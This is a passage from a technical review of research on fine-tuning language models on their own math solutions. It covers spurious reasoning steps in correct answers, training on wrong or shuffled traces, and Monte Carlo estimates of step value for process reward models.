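The researchers tested their explanation by deliberately adding spurious steps to correct solutions. To find such steps, they sampled continuations from each intermediate step of the model's wrong solutions and picked the steps that most often led to a wrong answer. They inserted these at random points in correct solutions to the same problems. The final answers stayed right, so the checker would have accepted all the altered solutions.

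RFT on this data made the model that had generated it worse than before. The researchers inspected some of the trained model's solutions and found that it often produced more spurious steps of the same kind. Further training with wrong solutions repaired much of the damage.

One altered solution is for a problem in which Carl takes 12 marbles out of a jar, loses half of them, takes out 10 more and receives 25 from his mother. The solution correctly calculates that he has 6 + 10 = 16 marbles before the gift. The next step, presumably the inserted one, adds 12 to get 28 marbles, supposedly the number left in the jar. The final calculation, 16 + 25 = 41, is right only because it uses the 16 instead of the 28. A model that has learned to produce totals like the 28 could easily use one on another problem.

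The experiment shows that misleading steps in correct solutions can hurt a model and that the model can learn to reproduce them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary RFT because the inserted steps differ from natural ones. The researchers took them from wrong solutions and chose them because they led the model astray, whereas natural spurious steps come from solutions that reached the right answer. The inserted steps were probably also more frequent. And because the researchers inserted the steps at random points, some of the resulting text makes little sense. In a problem about a couple's bags, the altered solution suddenly defines "T = 8" and concludes that "Keven is 2 pounds".

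Training on incoherent text might harm a model even if none of the text were misleading. One could test this by inserting true but irrelevant sentences at the same points. If these did as much harm, the cause would be the interruptions rather than bad reasoning. The result should also be weighed against experiments in which models trained on invalid reasoning without apparent harm.

The solution to the bags problem also contains a natural flaw. Kevin's full briefcase weighs twice as much as an 8-pound tote, which makes 16 pounds, but the solution gives its weight as 8 + 4 = 12. The contents do weigh 12 pounds, and the rest of the solution treats 12 as their weight, so the final answer is correct. Natural spurious steps often fit the surrounding text and are close to the truth, so it is hard to infer their effect from the effect of sentences about Keven.

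### Repetition and memorization

A fixed set of problems could also produce a plateau without any flawed reasoning, because new solutions may add less and less new information. Yuan and colleagues explain the diminishing returns in their own experiments this way. Three samples per problem were enough to raise accuracy by about 2 points over supervised fine-tuning. More samples usually helped further, but each doubling added less because it produced few new methods and no new problems.

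Their models kept improving even with more solutions per problem than Setlur and colleagues used. Pooling samples from four models gave them 12.8 different solutions per GSM8K problem, about 96,000 in all. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA reached 52.1 percent on this data, compared with 49.1 percent on its own samples and 43.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning. This result would be hard to explain if more correct solutions to the same problems generally did harm. But the models were weaker than DeepSeek-Math-7B and had more to learn, the solutions came from several models, and the filter removed arithmetic errors. Any of these differences could account for the better scaling.

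Less novelty can explain a plateau, but not a rise in the error rate. Memorization might explain the rise, because a model that trains on the same few thousand problems for long enough could learn details that apply only to them. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) separates two features of such training, repeated texts and a small number of problems.

The study trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved about 95 percent of the test problems, on its own correct solutions to other mathematics problems. One copy trained on 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each. Another trained on 4,480 different solutions once each, in the same number of updates. Afterwards their accuracy was practically the same, at 95.4 and 94.6 percent.

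The difference appeared when Sheikh trained both models on 8,544 everyday instructions and responses unrelated to mathematics. After one pass, the model that had seen repeated solutions fell to 86.0 percent, while the other stayed at 94.8. With 20 updates at three times the learning rate, the first fell to 59.3 percent and the second was again unharmed. Five updates on new reasoning examples restored almost all of the lost ability.

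A third copy trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but saw a different correct solution nearly every time it returned to a problem. The later training did not harm it, so the damage came from repeating the same texts rather than from having few problems. The larger datasets in the fixed-problem experiment are similar to this copy's training data because they add new solutions to old problems. This makes memorization a less likely cause of the rise in error on GSM8K. Setlur and colleagues also guarded against overtraining by keeping the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, that did best on separate validation problems.

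However, a model that starts at 95 percent has little left to learn, and Sheikh got a different result in a further experiment on multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7. The model initially succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time within the limit of 2,048 tokens. This time repetition hurt immediately, with accuracy at 37.9 percent after training on repeated solutions and 66.3 percent after training on many problems seen once. Training on few problems with fresh solutions gave a result in between, so having few problems also limited what the model learned. The worked solutions came from a solver program and presumably contained no spurious steps.

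DeepSeek-Math-7B in 2024 was somewhere between these cases, with some skill in mathematics and a lot still to learn, so a shortage of problems could explain at least part of its plateau. Removing the flawed solutions from the fixed-problem datasets and repeating the training would test this. If spurious steps caused the plateau, adding more solutions should then continue to help.

### Filtering out flawed reasoning

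Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the fixed-problem or insertion experiments. The closest independent test is *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own solutions to the GSM8K training problems. Each of the five rounds started from the previous round's model and sampled eight new solutions per problem. One version kept every correct solution. Another also checked the reasoning with a program that recalculated the arithmetic, looked for quantities that changed without explanation between steps, and rejected impossible values such as a negative number of people.

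In the first round, these additional checks removed 34 percent of the correct solutions. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test problems.

| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Answer and reasoning | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

As the argument about spurious steps predicts, improvement from training on answers alone levels off, while training on the same problems with checked reasoning continues to improve the model. Zhang reports that evaluations of the same model vary by 1 to 2 points. The gap of 5 points in the last round is larger than this variation, but the decline from 86.6 to 85.8 percent is not.

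Still, the comparison does not establish that removing flaws caused the gain. It has no control in which a random third of the correct solutions is discarded. The checks also favor solutions with explicit equations and consistent names for quantities, a style that may be useful in itself. They are fairly lenient towards real errors, since a solution passes with one wrong calculation in five, or with no recognizable calculations. The model writes long reasoning and had at most 2,048 tokens for each test answer, so some of the improvement could come from learning to finish within that limit. The paper gives no results for repeated training runs. According to its discussion section, stability over many rounds "remains to be confirmed", which seems inconsistent with its five-round table.

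There is little direct evidence on whether flawed reasoning becomes more frequent, but in the same study, answer-only training preserved the flaws without amplifying them. With the answer-only filter, 15.9 percent of correct solutions failed the arithmetic check in the first round and 15.3 percent in the fifth. The share hardly changed, as in the calculation where the ratio of clean to flawed solutions stays at 3 to 1. The number of correct solutions also grew only slightly, so solutions with right answers and bad arithmetic remained at about 12 percent of everything the model produced. When the filter also checked the reasoning, the failure rate among correct solutions fell to 9.1 percent.

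In online reinforcement learning, flawed solutions can even become rarer. *FAPO* (2025) reports that 20 to 40 percent of correct solutions from various models were flawed, and that flawed solutions were most common early in training and became substantially rarer later. One plausible reason is that online training normally penalizes wrong solutions, so a flawed habit that sometimes produces the right answer becomes less likely each time it produces a wrong one. Training only on correct solutions doesn't include this penalty.

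## Evidence that wrong steps in training data can be harmless

In some experiments, models did better when every step in their training data was replaced with a wrong one than when the steps were valid. If flawed steps damage a model, these models should have done much worse. Researchers have also reported large gains from training models on solutions with wrong final answers, which RFT discards.

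### Right paths after the wrong search

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on mazes from scratch, so the models had no earlier knowledge to rely on. Each training example contained a 30-by-30 maze, a log of an A* search for the goal, and a correct path. A* is a standard algorithm that always explores next the cell with the smallest sum of distance traveled and estimated distance remaining. Each log entry records one operation, so a program can check whether a log written by the model is a valid search of the maze. Researchers in this area call the text before the answer a trace.

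The researchers corrupted the data by shuffling the traces among the problems, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with a search of some other maze. A model trained on this data wrote irrelevant searches, which often explored wall cells, but it still usually gave a correct path. The table shows the percentage of test mazes that these models and a pretrained one solved.

| Traces in the training data | From scratch: familiar type of maze | From scratch: long corridors | Pretrained: familiar type of maze | Pretrained: long corridors |
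|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Valid | 79.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| From other mazes | 83.3 | 52.6 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

Models trained from scratch with irrelevant traces did about as well as those trained with valid ones, and far better than those trained without traces. With a different type of maze, which can contain loops, the models trained with irrelevant traces did much better, solving 89.1 percent of mazes against 56.2 percent for those trained with valid traces. The advantage persisted when the researchers repeated the training from different random parameters (86.8 against 64.9 percent).

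Reinforcement learning on final answers then improved all these models without making their traces more meaningful. For the model trained on irrelevant traces, accuracy on the familiar mazes rose from 83.3 to 99.5 percent, though it still produced no valid traces. For the model trained on valid searches of mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of its correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

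For the pretrained model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, however, irrelevant traces were slightly worse than no traces, and valid traces were clearly better on mazes with long corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues consider this largely consistent with their main finding, because training with irrelevant traces raised accuracy from 1.3 to 98.0 percent. But training on paths alone raised it to 99.7 percent, so the gain can't be attributed to the traces. Perhaps irrelevant traces helped the blank model because a search of any maze shows how the cells of a grid connect, which the pretrained model had already learned. The results for the pretrained model are more relevant to RFT, which also starts from pretrained models.

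### Training on wrong solutions

Solutions with wrong answers can also be useful training data. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,000 long solutions from a public collection generated with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. One version of the data contained only correct solutions, and the other contained only wrong solutions to the same problems. Training on the wrong solutions raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 10.0 to 41.7 percent, and training on the correct ones raised it to 52.8 percent. On the 2025 problems, accuracy rose from 13.3 percent to 34.0 percent with the wrong solutions and to 39.4 percent with the correct ones.

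Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to useful steps in the wrong solutions, which often check earlier work or try another approach. The model may also have simply learned to reason for longer. Training on correct solutions still worked better, but each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap was about three problems in 2024 and fewer than two in 2025.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Shape of Thought*. They drew 64 solutions per problem from Gemma-2-27B and trained smaller models on either correct or wrong ones. On three of the four tasks, they also compared these with solutions written by people. The table gives the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's best accuracy during training, in percent. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and MBPP consists of short programming problems.

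| Task | Human-written solutions | Wrong solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MATH | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MBPP | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | none available | 16 | 36 |

The wrong solutions beat the human-written ones on all three tasks, but this is weak evidence about the effect of errors, because the human solutions were also in a less familiar style. Just having the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrase the human solutions raised accuracy on MATH from 17 to 20 percent, and from 30 to 37 percent for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma. It is fairer to compare correct and wrong solutions from the same model, and the correct ones did better on every task except GSM8K. The wrong ones led there by two points, with 594 solutions of each kind, and that gap could easily be chance.

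A further experiment trained the small Gemma model on increasing shares of completely flawed solutions to MATH problems. The researchers prompted the larger model for these solutions, which contained invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct ones. Accuracy was 23 percent with no flawed solutions, 18 percent when a quarter were flawed, 14 percent at half, 12 percent at three quarters and 8 percent when all were. Before training, the model had scored 12 percent without examples in the prompt and 17 percent with four, so training only on flawed solutions made it less accurate.

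This result helps explain why ordinary wrong solutions are useful. Training on them gave 19 percent accuracy, against 8 percent for the completely flawed ones, although both kinds ended in wrong answers and came from the same model. Both kinds were also almost equally predictable for the small model at the start of training, so familiarity of style does not explain the difference. The likely cause is the good steps in ordinary wrong solutions. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong solutions from the larger Gemma model and found only minor problems in six. Of ten correct solutions, four were fundamentally flawed.

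Training on wrong solutions hurt performance in a study of mid-training, a stage of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) prompted a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to solve GSM8K problems by various strategies, such as working backward. They fine-tuned the model on its own solutions and then trained it with GRPO. Fine-tuning on correct solutions by 16 strategies before GRPO raised the average share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts to 48.1 percent, from 44.2 percent with GRPO alone. When the solutions had wrong answers, the model did worse than with GRPO alone on all six benchmarks, and adding more strategies did not help.

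The source of the solutions could explain the conflict. A weaker model can learn methods and habits it lacks from a stronger model's wrong solutions, and this benefit may outweigh the harm from the errors. A model's own wrong solutions contain much less that is new to it. But the studies also differ in their models, problems and later training, and none varied the source alone. All three also trained the models to produce wrong final answers, which RFT never does, so their results don't show how much harm wrong steps do when the final answer is right.

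### Useful traces and valid traces

A trace is valid if all its steps are valid, and useful if writing it makes the model more likely to answer correctly. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so intermediate text can help by storing results and allowing more computation before the answer, even if its reasoning is unsound.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two properties using artificial word problems. It shares two authors with the maze study and similarly trains small models from scratch. A program generates each problem and records which quantities depend on which, so another program can check every step of a trace. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The training problems need up to 15 operations, and some test problems need as many as 23.

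The researchers corrupted the traces either by swapping them between problems or by taking the first part of a trace and shuffling its tokens, which kept the names and numbers but made the text unreadable. No trace from a model trained on either kind of data passed the checker. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Traces in the training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
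|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

With 30 percent of the sentences scrambled, the model solved three times as many of the 15-operation problems as a model trained without traces, even though none of its traces were valid. Light scrambling did no measurable harm, perhaps because the scrambled text still contains the number that a trace must first copy from the problem.

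Swapped traces worked much worse here than in the mazes. The model scored 81.7 percent with them, which was lower than its score with no traces at all, and that score came from short problems that need little written work. On the longest problems, it scored barely above the roughly 15 percent that a program could get by always answering zero. Choosing swapped traces with the same number of operations as the valid ones made no difference. Extra text therefore helped only if it contained information about the problem.

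Valid training traces greatly improved accuracy on long problems but did not guarantee valid reasoning. When the model trained only on valid traces answered correctly, its trace was invalid in 0.5 percent of cases on problems with 15 operations, 7.5 percent on those with 20, and 31.6 percent (750 of 2,376) on those with 23. Flawed positives can therefore appear without any flawed training data when a model attempts problems harder than those it trained on. Similarly, in the maze study, the share of correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 87.9 to as little as 51.8 percent when the searches were longer than any in the training data.

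In one of the generated problems, a wrong step can leave the answer unchanged. Each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. To count the organs in a manatee, a trace should add the last two numbers. If it uses the number of manatees in the marsh instead of the number of glands, the step makes no sense, but the sum is the same because both numbers are 21.

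Such coincidences are unusually common in this setting, because only 23 values are possible and multiplying a wrong number by zero in a later step removes the error. These two causes account for 353 of the 750 invalid traces. The checker could not read another 352, which may reflect their formatting more than their reasoning. The 31.6 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the rate in ordinary word problems.

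### Random errors and bad habits

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that irrelevant traces helped in mazes but not in long word problems because the long problems need more operations in sequence than the model can perform without writing down intermediate results. An unfamiliar maze has a different layout, but the grid stays the same size. One could test this explanation by training a model on irrelevant traces and then giving it mazes that need longer searches. If the explanation is right, the number of steps a problem requires matters more than whether it is a puzzle or a word problem.

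Experiments in ordinary language are inconclusive. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) fine-tuned pretrained models to answer questions about short texts, such as where a person worked during a certain period. Each trace named the type of question and the relevant facts. In the corrupted traces both were wrong, but the final answer was still right. Valid traces gave higher accuracy in four of the seven combinations of model and dataset, and corrupted traces did in the other three. With one model, corrupted traces were 11 points better than valid ones on one dataset and 6 points worse on another. But in five of the seven combinations, training without any traces beat training with valid ones. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether errors hurt, because in most cases the model didn't need the traces.

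A model also learns different things from swapped traces and natural flaws. A search of another maze contains no information about the right path, so a model learns to ignore the trace when answering. But the false conversion in Kimber's pizza recipe supplies the 8 that the next step needs, so a model learns to use it. Replacing all the steps could therefore be harmless even if a smaller number of plausible errors were harmful.

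Partial swapping gives this idea some support. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on 50,000 mazes with different shares of swapped traces. Accuracy fell at first as the share rose, then recovered, and it was at least as high with every trace swapped as with none. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. This may be because a model trained on a mixture cannot learn when to rely on its trace. RFT data also mixes sound and flawed reasoning, so it resembles the partial swaps, which lowered accuracy, more closely than the full swap.

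The kind of error may matter too. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), cited by Chandra and colleagues, found that language models tolerate many isolated miscalculations in training data but are very sensitive to errors that corrupt all the later steps. This is consistent with Setlur and colleagues' finding that inserting misleading steps into correct solutions was harmful.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of systematic errors. To do so, researchers could add the same number of false steps to two copies of a set of correct solutions, using a different error each time in one copy and repeating a few errors throughout the other. If only the repeated errors reduced accuracy on new problems, results from random corruption would be a poor way to estimate the harm done by spurious steps.

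## Measuring how much a single step helps or hurts

Experiments that corrupt training data measure the combined effect of many changed steps. To find the harmful step in a particular solution, researchers cut the solution off at different points and let the model finish it many times from each. If the model usually reaches the right answer from one point but rarely from the next, the step between them was harmful.

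### Step value and step advantage

The value of a step is the probability that the model reaches the right answer when it continues from there. Let *y*<sub>1:i</sub> be the first *i* steps of a solution to problem *x*, and let μ be the policy that writes the rest. Then the value is

$$Q_\mu(x, y_{1:i}) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{1:i})}\left[\, r(x, [y_{1:i}, y']) \,\right]$$

where *y*′ is the sampled remainder and *r* is the checker's verdict. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it:

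$$A_\mu(x, y_{1:i}) = Q_\mu(x, y_{1:i}) - Q_\mu(x, y_{1:i-1})$$

For the opening step, the value before it is simply the model's success rate on the problem.

The table uses the flawed solution to Ken's problem that gives the weight of the brownies as 6 pounds and still arrives at 16. It splits the solution's second sentence into two steps, and its values are invented.

| Last step written | Value | Advantage |
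|---|---|---|
| None (problem only) | 0.60 | |
| The beans weigh 2 pounds. | 0.60 | 0 |
| The brownies weigh 3 × 2 = 6 pounds, | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| so the box weighs 6. | 0.70 | +0.50 |

Restating the weight of the beans neither helps nor hurts. The false step about the brownies hurts, because most continuations now add 6 to 2 and get 8. The next step reverses the harm by giving the correct weight of the box.

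A step can have a large positive advantage without being especially good, because it may mostly undo the damage from the step before it. Here, 0.40 of the +0.50 makes up for the previous step's drop, so the two steps together gain 0.10.

If the same model writes both the steps and the continuations, the value before a step is the average value of the model's possible next steps, weighted by their probabilities. The advantage therefore compares a step with the model's average next step at that point. If the model makes the false statement about the brownies 20 percent of the time, its other next steps must average 0.70 in value, because 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.60. Their average advantage is only +0.10 because the model already writes one of them most of the time.

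A program estimates a value by sampling several continuations from the same point and calculating the share that reach the right answer. This method, called Monte Carlo estimation, doesn't require anyone to judge the step itself. Setlur and colleagues applied it to Betty's solution, where the estimates identified the spurious step. In their other printed examples, the steps with the lowest advantages were also wrong or irrelevant. These are selected illustrations, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

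The sampling takes a manageable amount of compute for short solutions. The value at the start is already known from RFT as the share of its original samples that were correct, and the value at the end is the checker's verdict, so a four-step solution needs continuations from only the three points between steps. With four such solutions to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems and eight continuations per point, the total is about 717,000 continuations, slightly fewer than the 747,000 full solutions that RFT samples.

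Longer solutions take more computation to evaluate. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a method called OmegaPRM that reduces this computation by using a binary search to find the first error. It tests the middle of the solution, then the middle of the half that should contain the error, and so on. A 16-step solution needs about four tests this way. But the search relies on the value staying low after the error, so it can miss the first error in a solution that goes wrong, recovers and goes wrong again.

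### Where wrong solutions lose their chance

The advantages of the steps in a solution add up to its final result minus the value at the start. If the model solves a problem 60 percent of the time, they add up to +0.40 in a correct solution and −0.60 in a wrong one. A wrong solution to this problem must therefore contain at least one step with a negative advantage, while a correct one may contain none. This makes wrong solutions informative, because somewhere in them the model lost its chance of success.

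In the wrong solution to Ken's problem, the brownies add 6 pounds instead of 4, and the box ends up at 20 pounds. Suppose the values are 0.60 at the start, 0.60 after the first beans, 0.05 after the brownies, 0.03 after the second helping of beans and 0 at the end. The brownie step accounts for 0.55 of the 0.60 lost. The last two steps apply correct arithmetic to a wrong weight and lose only 0.05 between them. A penalty based on the final answer would fall on all four steps, including the correct first one. Per-step DPO, the training method that Setlur and colleagues studied, instead cuts a wrong solution off at the step where it fails.

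Wrong solutions are less useful when the problem is far too hard for the model. If the model succeeds only 2 percent of the time, its chance of success falls from 0.02 to 0 over a wrong solution, and that drop is too small to trace to a particular step with a reasonable number of continuations.

In *FORKGRPO*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that early in training on GSM8K, 8 to 38 percent of the segments in wrong solutions raised the estimated value, and 1 to 5 percent of the segments in correct solutions lowered it. They used LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in blanks. During training it filled them from left to right, so the researchers could sample continuations much as they would from an ordinary model.

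The low rate in correct solutions suggests that damaging steps are uncommon there, at least on easy problems. It could also mean that the model could recover from most bad steps, so those steps showed no loss. Each estimate came from eight continuations, so chance accounts for some of these segments.

### How many continuations are enough

With *M* independent continuations and a true value of *Q*, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

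$$\sqrt{\frac{Q(1-Q)}{M}}$$

With eight continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18, so estimates near 0.35 or 0.65 are common. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. An advantage is the difference between two estimates, so it contains the errors of both.

Large losses are still fairly easy to detect. If the value falls from 0.60 to 0.20, eight continuations at each point will show no fall about 7 percent of the time. If it falls only to 0.50, they will show no fall 44 percent of the time. Reducing the standard error of this smaller difference to 0.05 would take almost 200 continuations at each point.

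Searching for the worst step is also unreliable because the lowest estimate is often low by chance. Suppose a solution has ten harmless steps, each with a true value of 0.60. With eight continuations per step, the probability that at least one estimate is 0.25 or lower is about 40 percent. In that case, a program that looks for a collapse in value would flag a harmless step.

Jia and colleagues tested how reliable such estimates are on GSM8K. They sampled 32 continuations from each of a set of intermediate points, then repeatedly drew smaller subsets and compared their estimates with those from all 32. Their reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the table also gives the error in the probability of a right answer, which is half as large.

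| Continuations | Average error in value (−1 to 1) | Same error as a probability | Agreement on whether the value rose or fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.145 | 74.4% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 84.1% |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.035 | 92.3% |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 94.8% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that eight continuations are a good compromise, but their table probably makes the estimates look better than they are. The 32 continuations used for comparison are themselves a sample and include each smaller subset, so the two estimates share some of their errors. Going from four continuations to eight should in theory shrink the error by about a third, but it shrinks by two thirds, and they do not explain why. The results also come from a diffusion model on easy problems, where many values are presumably close to 1 and so easy to estimate. Eight continuations may be much less reliable on harder problems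 or with another kind of model.

Discounting small changes can reduce the effect of noise in the estimates. Jia and colleagues multiply each estimated change *d* by *d*² / (*d*² + *u*), where *u* is an upper limit on the expected squared error. For probabilities estimated from eight continuations, *u* is 0.0625, so a fall of 0.40 counts as 0.29 and a fall of 0.10 counts as 0.01. This suppresses much of the noise, but also real effects of the same size, so a step that does slight damage would receive almost no penalty.

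*SCAN* (2025), which proposes a method for cleaning up sampled step labels, identifies noise and the amount of computation required as the two main difficulties. They are hard to solve together because the obvious way to reduce noise is to sample more, which takes more computation.

### Best-of-K continuations

The policy that writes the continuations doesn't have to be the model as it stands. Setlur and colleagues used a best-of-*K* policy, which makes *K* attempts from the same point and succeeds if at least one of them is right. If a single continuation succeeds with probability *q*, all *K* fail with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>K</sup>, so the best-of-*K* value is

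$$Q_{\text{best-of-}K} = 1 - (1-q)^K$$

They chose *K* = 5. In the flawed solution to Ken's problem, this raises the value before the false step from 0.60 to 0.99 and the value after it from 0.20 to 0.67. The damage shrinks from 0.40 to 0.32 but remains easy to see. However, the values of 0.60 and 0.70 become almost identical, at 0.990 and 0.998.

Setlur and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. One is that best-of-5 is a better policy than the model itself, so training on its values could lead to a larger improvement. The other is that a larger *K* lowers the variance of the estimates by bringing most values closer to 1. A single success or failure with probability *Q* has variance *Q*(1 − *Q*), which approaches 0 as *Q* approaches 1.

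| Success rate of one continuation | Best-of-5 value | Variance, one continuation | Variance, one best-of-5 trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Best-of-5 lowers the variance when a single continuation succeeds more than about a quarter of the time. Below that rate it raises the variance, and that is the range where a program looks for the step that ruined a solution. Each trial also takes five continuations instead of one.

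Even where the variance falls, the steps don't become easier to tell apart, because the differences between their values shrink too. Suppose a program has 40 continuations from each of two points, whose true values are 0.60 and 0.50. The difference is 0.9 standard errors if the program counts each continuation separately, but only 0.3 if it groups them into eight best-of-5 trials. For values of 0.60 and 0.20, grouping reduces the difference from 4.0 to 1.9 standard errors. It would be better to estimate the ordinary success rate from all 40 continuations and put it into the formula.

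The better argument for best-of-*K* is that it emphasizes progress on hard problems. A step that raises the success rate from 0.02 to 0.10 raises the best-of-5 value from 0.10 to 0.41. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) examines more generally which policy should write the continuations used to measure a step, and calls this policy the prover. It finds that a good prover distinguishes between the steps of the model being trained more clearly than that model does, without being too different from it. An expert who could rescue almost any solution would be a poor prover because almost every step would have a value near 1. The paper recommends best-of-*K* as a starting point and tests *K* up to 32.

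A large *K* can hide spurious steps in the same way. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a single success among *K* attempts gives a step a high estimate, which may make a spurious step look important.

### When a spurious step looks better and better

An estimate of how a step will do on new problems can be wrong even without sampling error. If a model has learned to recover from a spurious step on its training problems, most continuations from that step end in the right answer, so the step has a high value. Training on advantages then makes the step more frequent and gives the model more practice in recovering from it, which raises the next estimates further. Setlur and colleagues call this a "downward spiral".

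In an invented example of one round, the model writes a spurious step 20 percent of the time at a certain point in a training problem.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of solutions with the spurious step | 20% | 80% |
| Value after the spurious step | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Value after the other steps | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Value before either | 0.60 | 0.835 |
| Advantage of the spurious step | +0.10 | +0.065 |
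| Advantage of the other steps | −0.025 | −0.26 |

The value of the spurious step rises, as Setlur and colleagues predict, but its advantage falls because the model now usually takes that step. The advantage of the other steps falls much more. They are as good as before, but they now look clearly harmful, and further training would make them even rarer. The success rate on this problem has risen to 83.5 percent, so the training results would not show that the spurious step fails on other problems.

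If a lucky sample caused the first overestimate, new samples would tend to correct it, but they can't correct an estimate that is accurate for the training problem and misleading about other problems. Setlur and colleagues justify their choice of *K* = 5 partly by its lower variance, but lower variance could only help against lucky samples. Best-of-5 would give an even higher value to a step from which the model usually recovers.

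Their account implies that the method works best before the model has learned its training solutions too well. A model that reproduces a flawed solution imperfectly will often fail after the spurious step, which gives the step a low value. If the model has memorized the solution, it will reach the right answer every time, and the step will not get a low value. They found a similar effect in a simple path-finding task, where training with wrong solutions brought no improvement once the initial model had memorized its training data. One precaution would be to estimate step values on problems the model has not trained on, or to use a version of the model saved before it trained on the problems in question.

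### Usefulness and truth

A step's value measures how useful the step is to one model on one problem, not whether it is true. A false step can have a high value if the model later corrects it, and a true step can have a low value if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

The difference matters for process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. Many developers train them on labels derived from continuations, because labels from people are expensive. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared such labels with two alternatives. They labeled 860,000 solutions by sampling eight continuations after each step and counting the step as correct if at least one reached the right answer. For the first alternative, they had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model check each step of the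 same solutions. The second was a public collection of about 264,000 samples labeled by people.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label and tested it on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or recognize that there is none. The ProcessBench scores combine accuracy on solutions with and without errors. The last column gives the percentage of problems solved when the trained model picked the best of eight solutions.

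| Labels | Easy problems (GSM8K) | Olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Average of four sets | Picking the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judged | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Sampled labels gave the best results on easy problems and by far the worst on hard ones. The model trained on them flagged errors in almost half of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions, compared with about 5 percent for the model trained on judged labels. The labeling rule partly explains this, because it counts a step as wrong only if all eight continuations fail. If a sound step on a hard problem has a value of 0.02, that happens 85 percent of the time. Ken's false step about the brownies, with a value of 0.20, would count as correct 83 percent of the time.

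The last column reverses the order, but the differences are small and no model beats a simple majority vote among the eight answers (66.2 percent). Zhang and colleagues point out that this test gives a model credit for picking right answers, however bad the reasoning. In their test on flawed positives, a model trained on an older public set of sampled labels found the error in 1.2 percent of the 259 flawed positives from Omni-MATH, compared with 28.2 percent for the model trained on human labels.

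The comparison between sampled and judged labels is well controlled because both sets cover the same solutions. The human labels cover different solutions, so their advantage may partly come from the choice of problems and solutions.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared sampled labels with human judgments. The labels came from continuations by seven Qwen models and matched the human ones only 61 to 67 percent of the time. Labels from larger models matched no more often, perhaps because larger models can recover from more errors. In one solution, a model trained on sampled labels gave 89 points out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as a prime number, although 481 is 13 × 37.

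Xie and colleagues then used a language model to identify continuations that reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step in question, and counted these as failures. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67 and 71 percent. This gain is modest, and the method does not address the opposite error, where continuations fail after a sound step.

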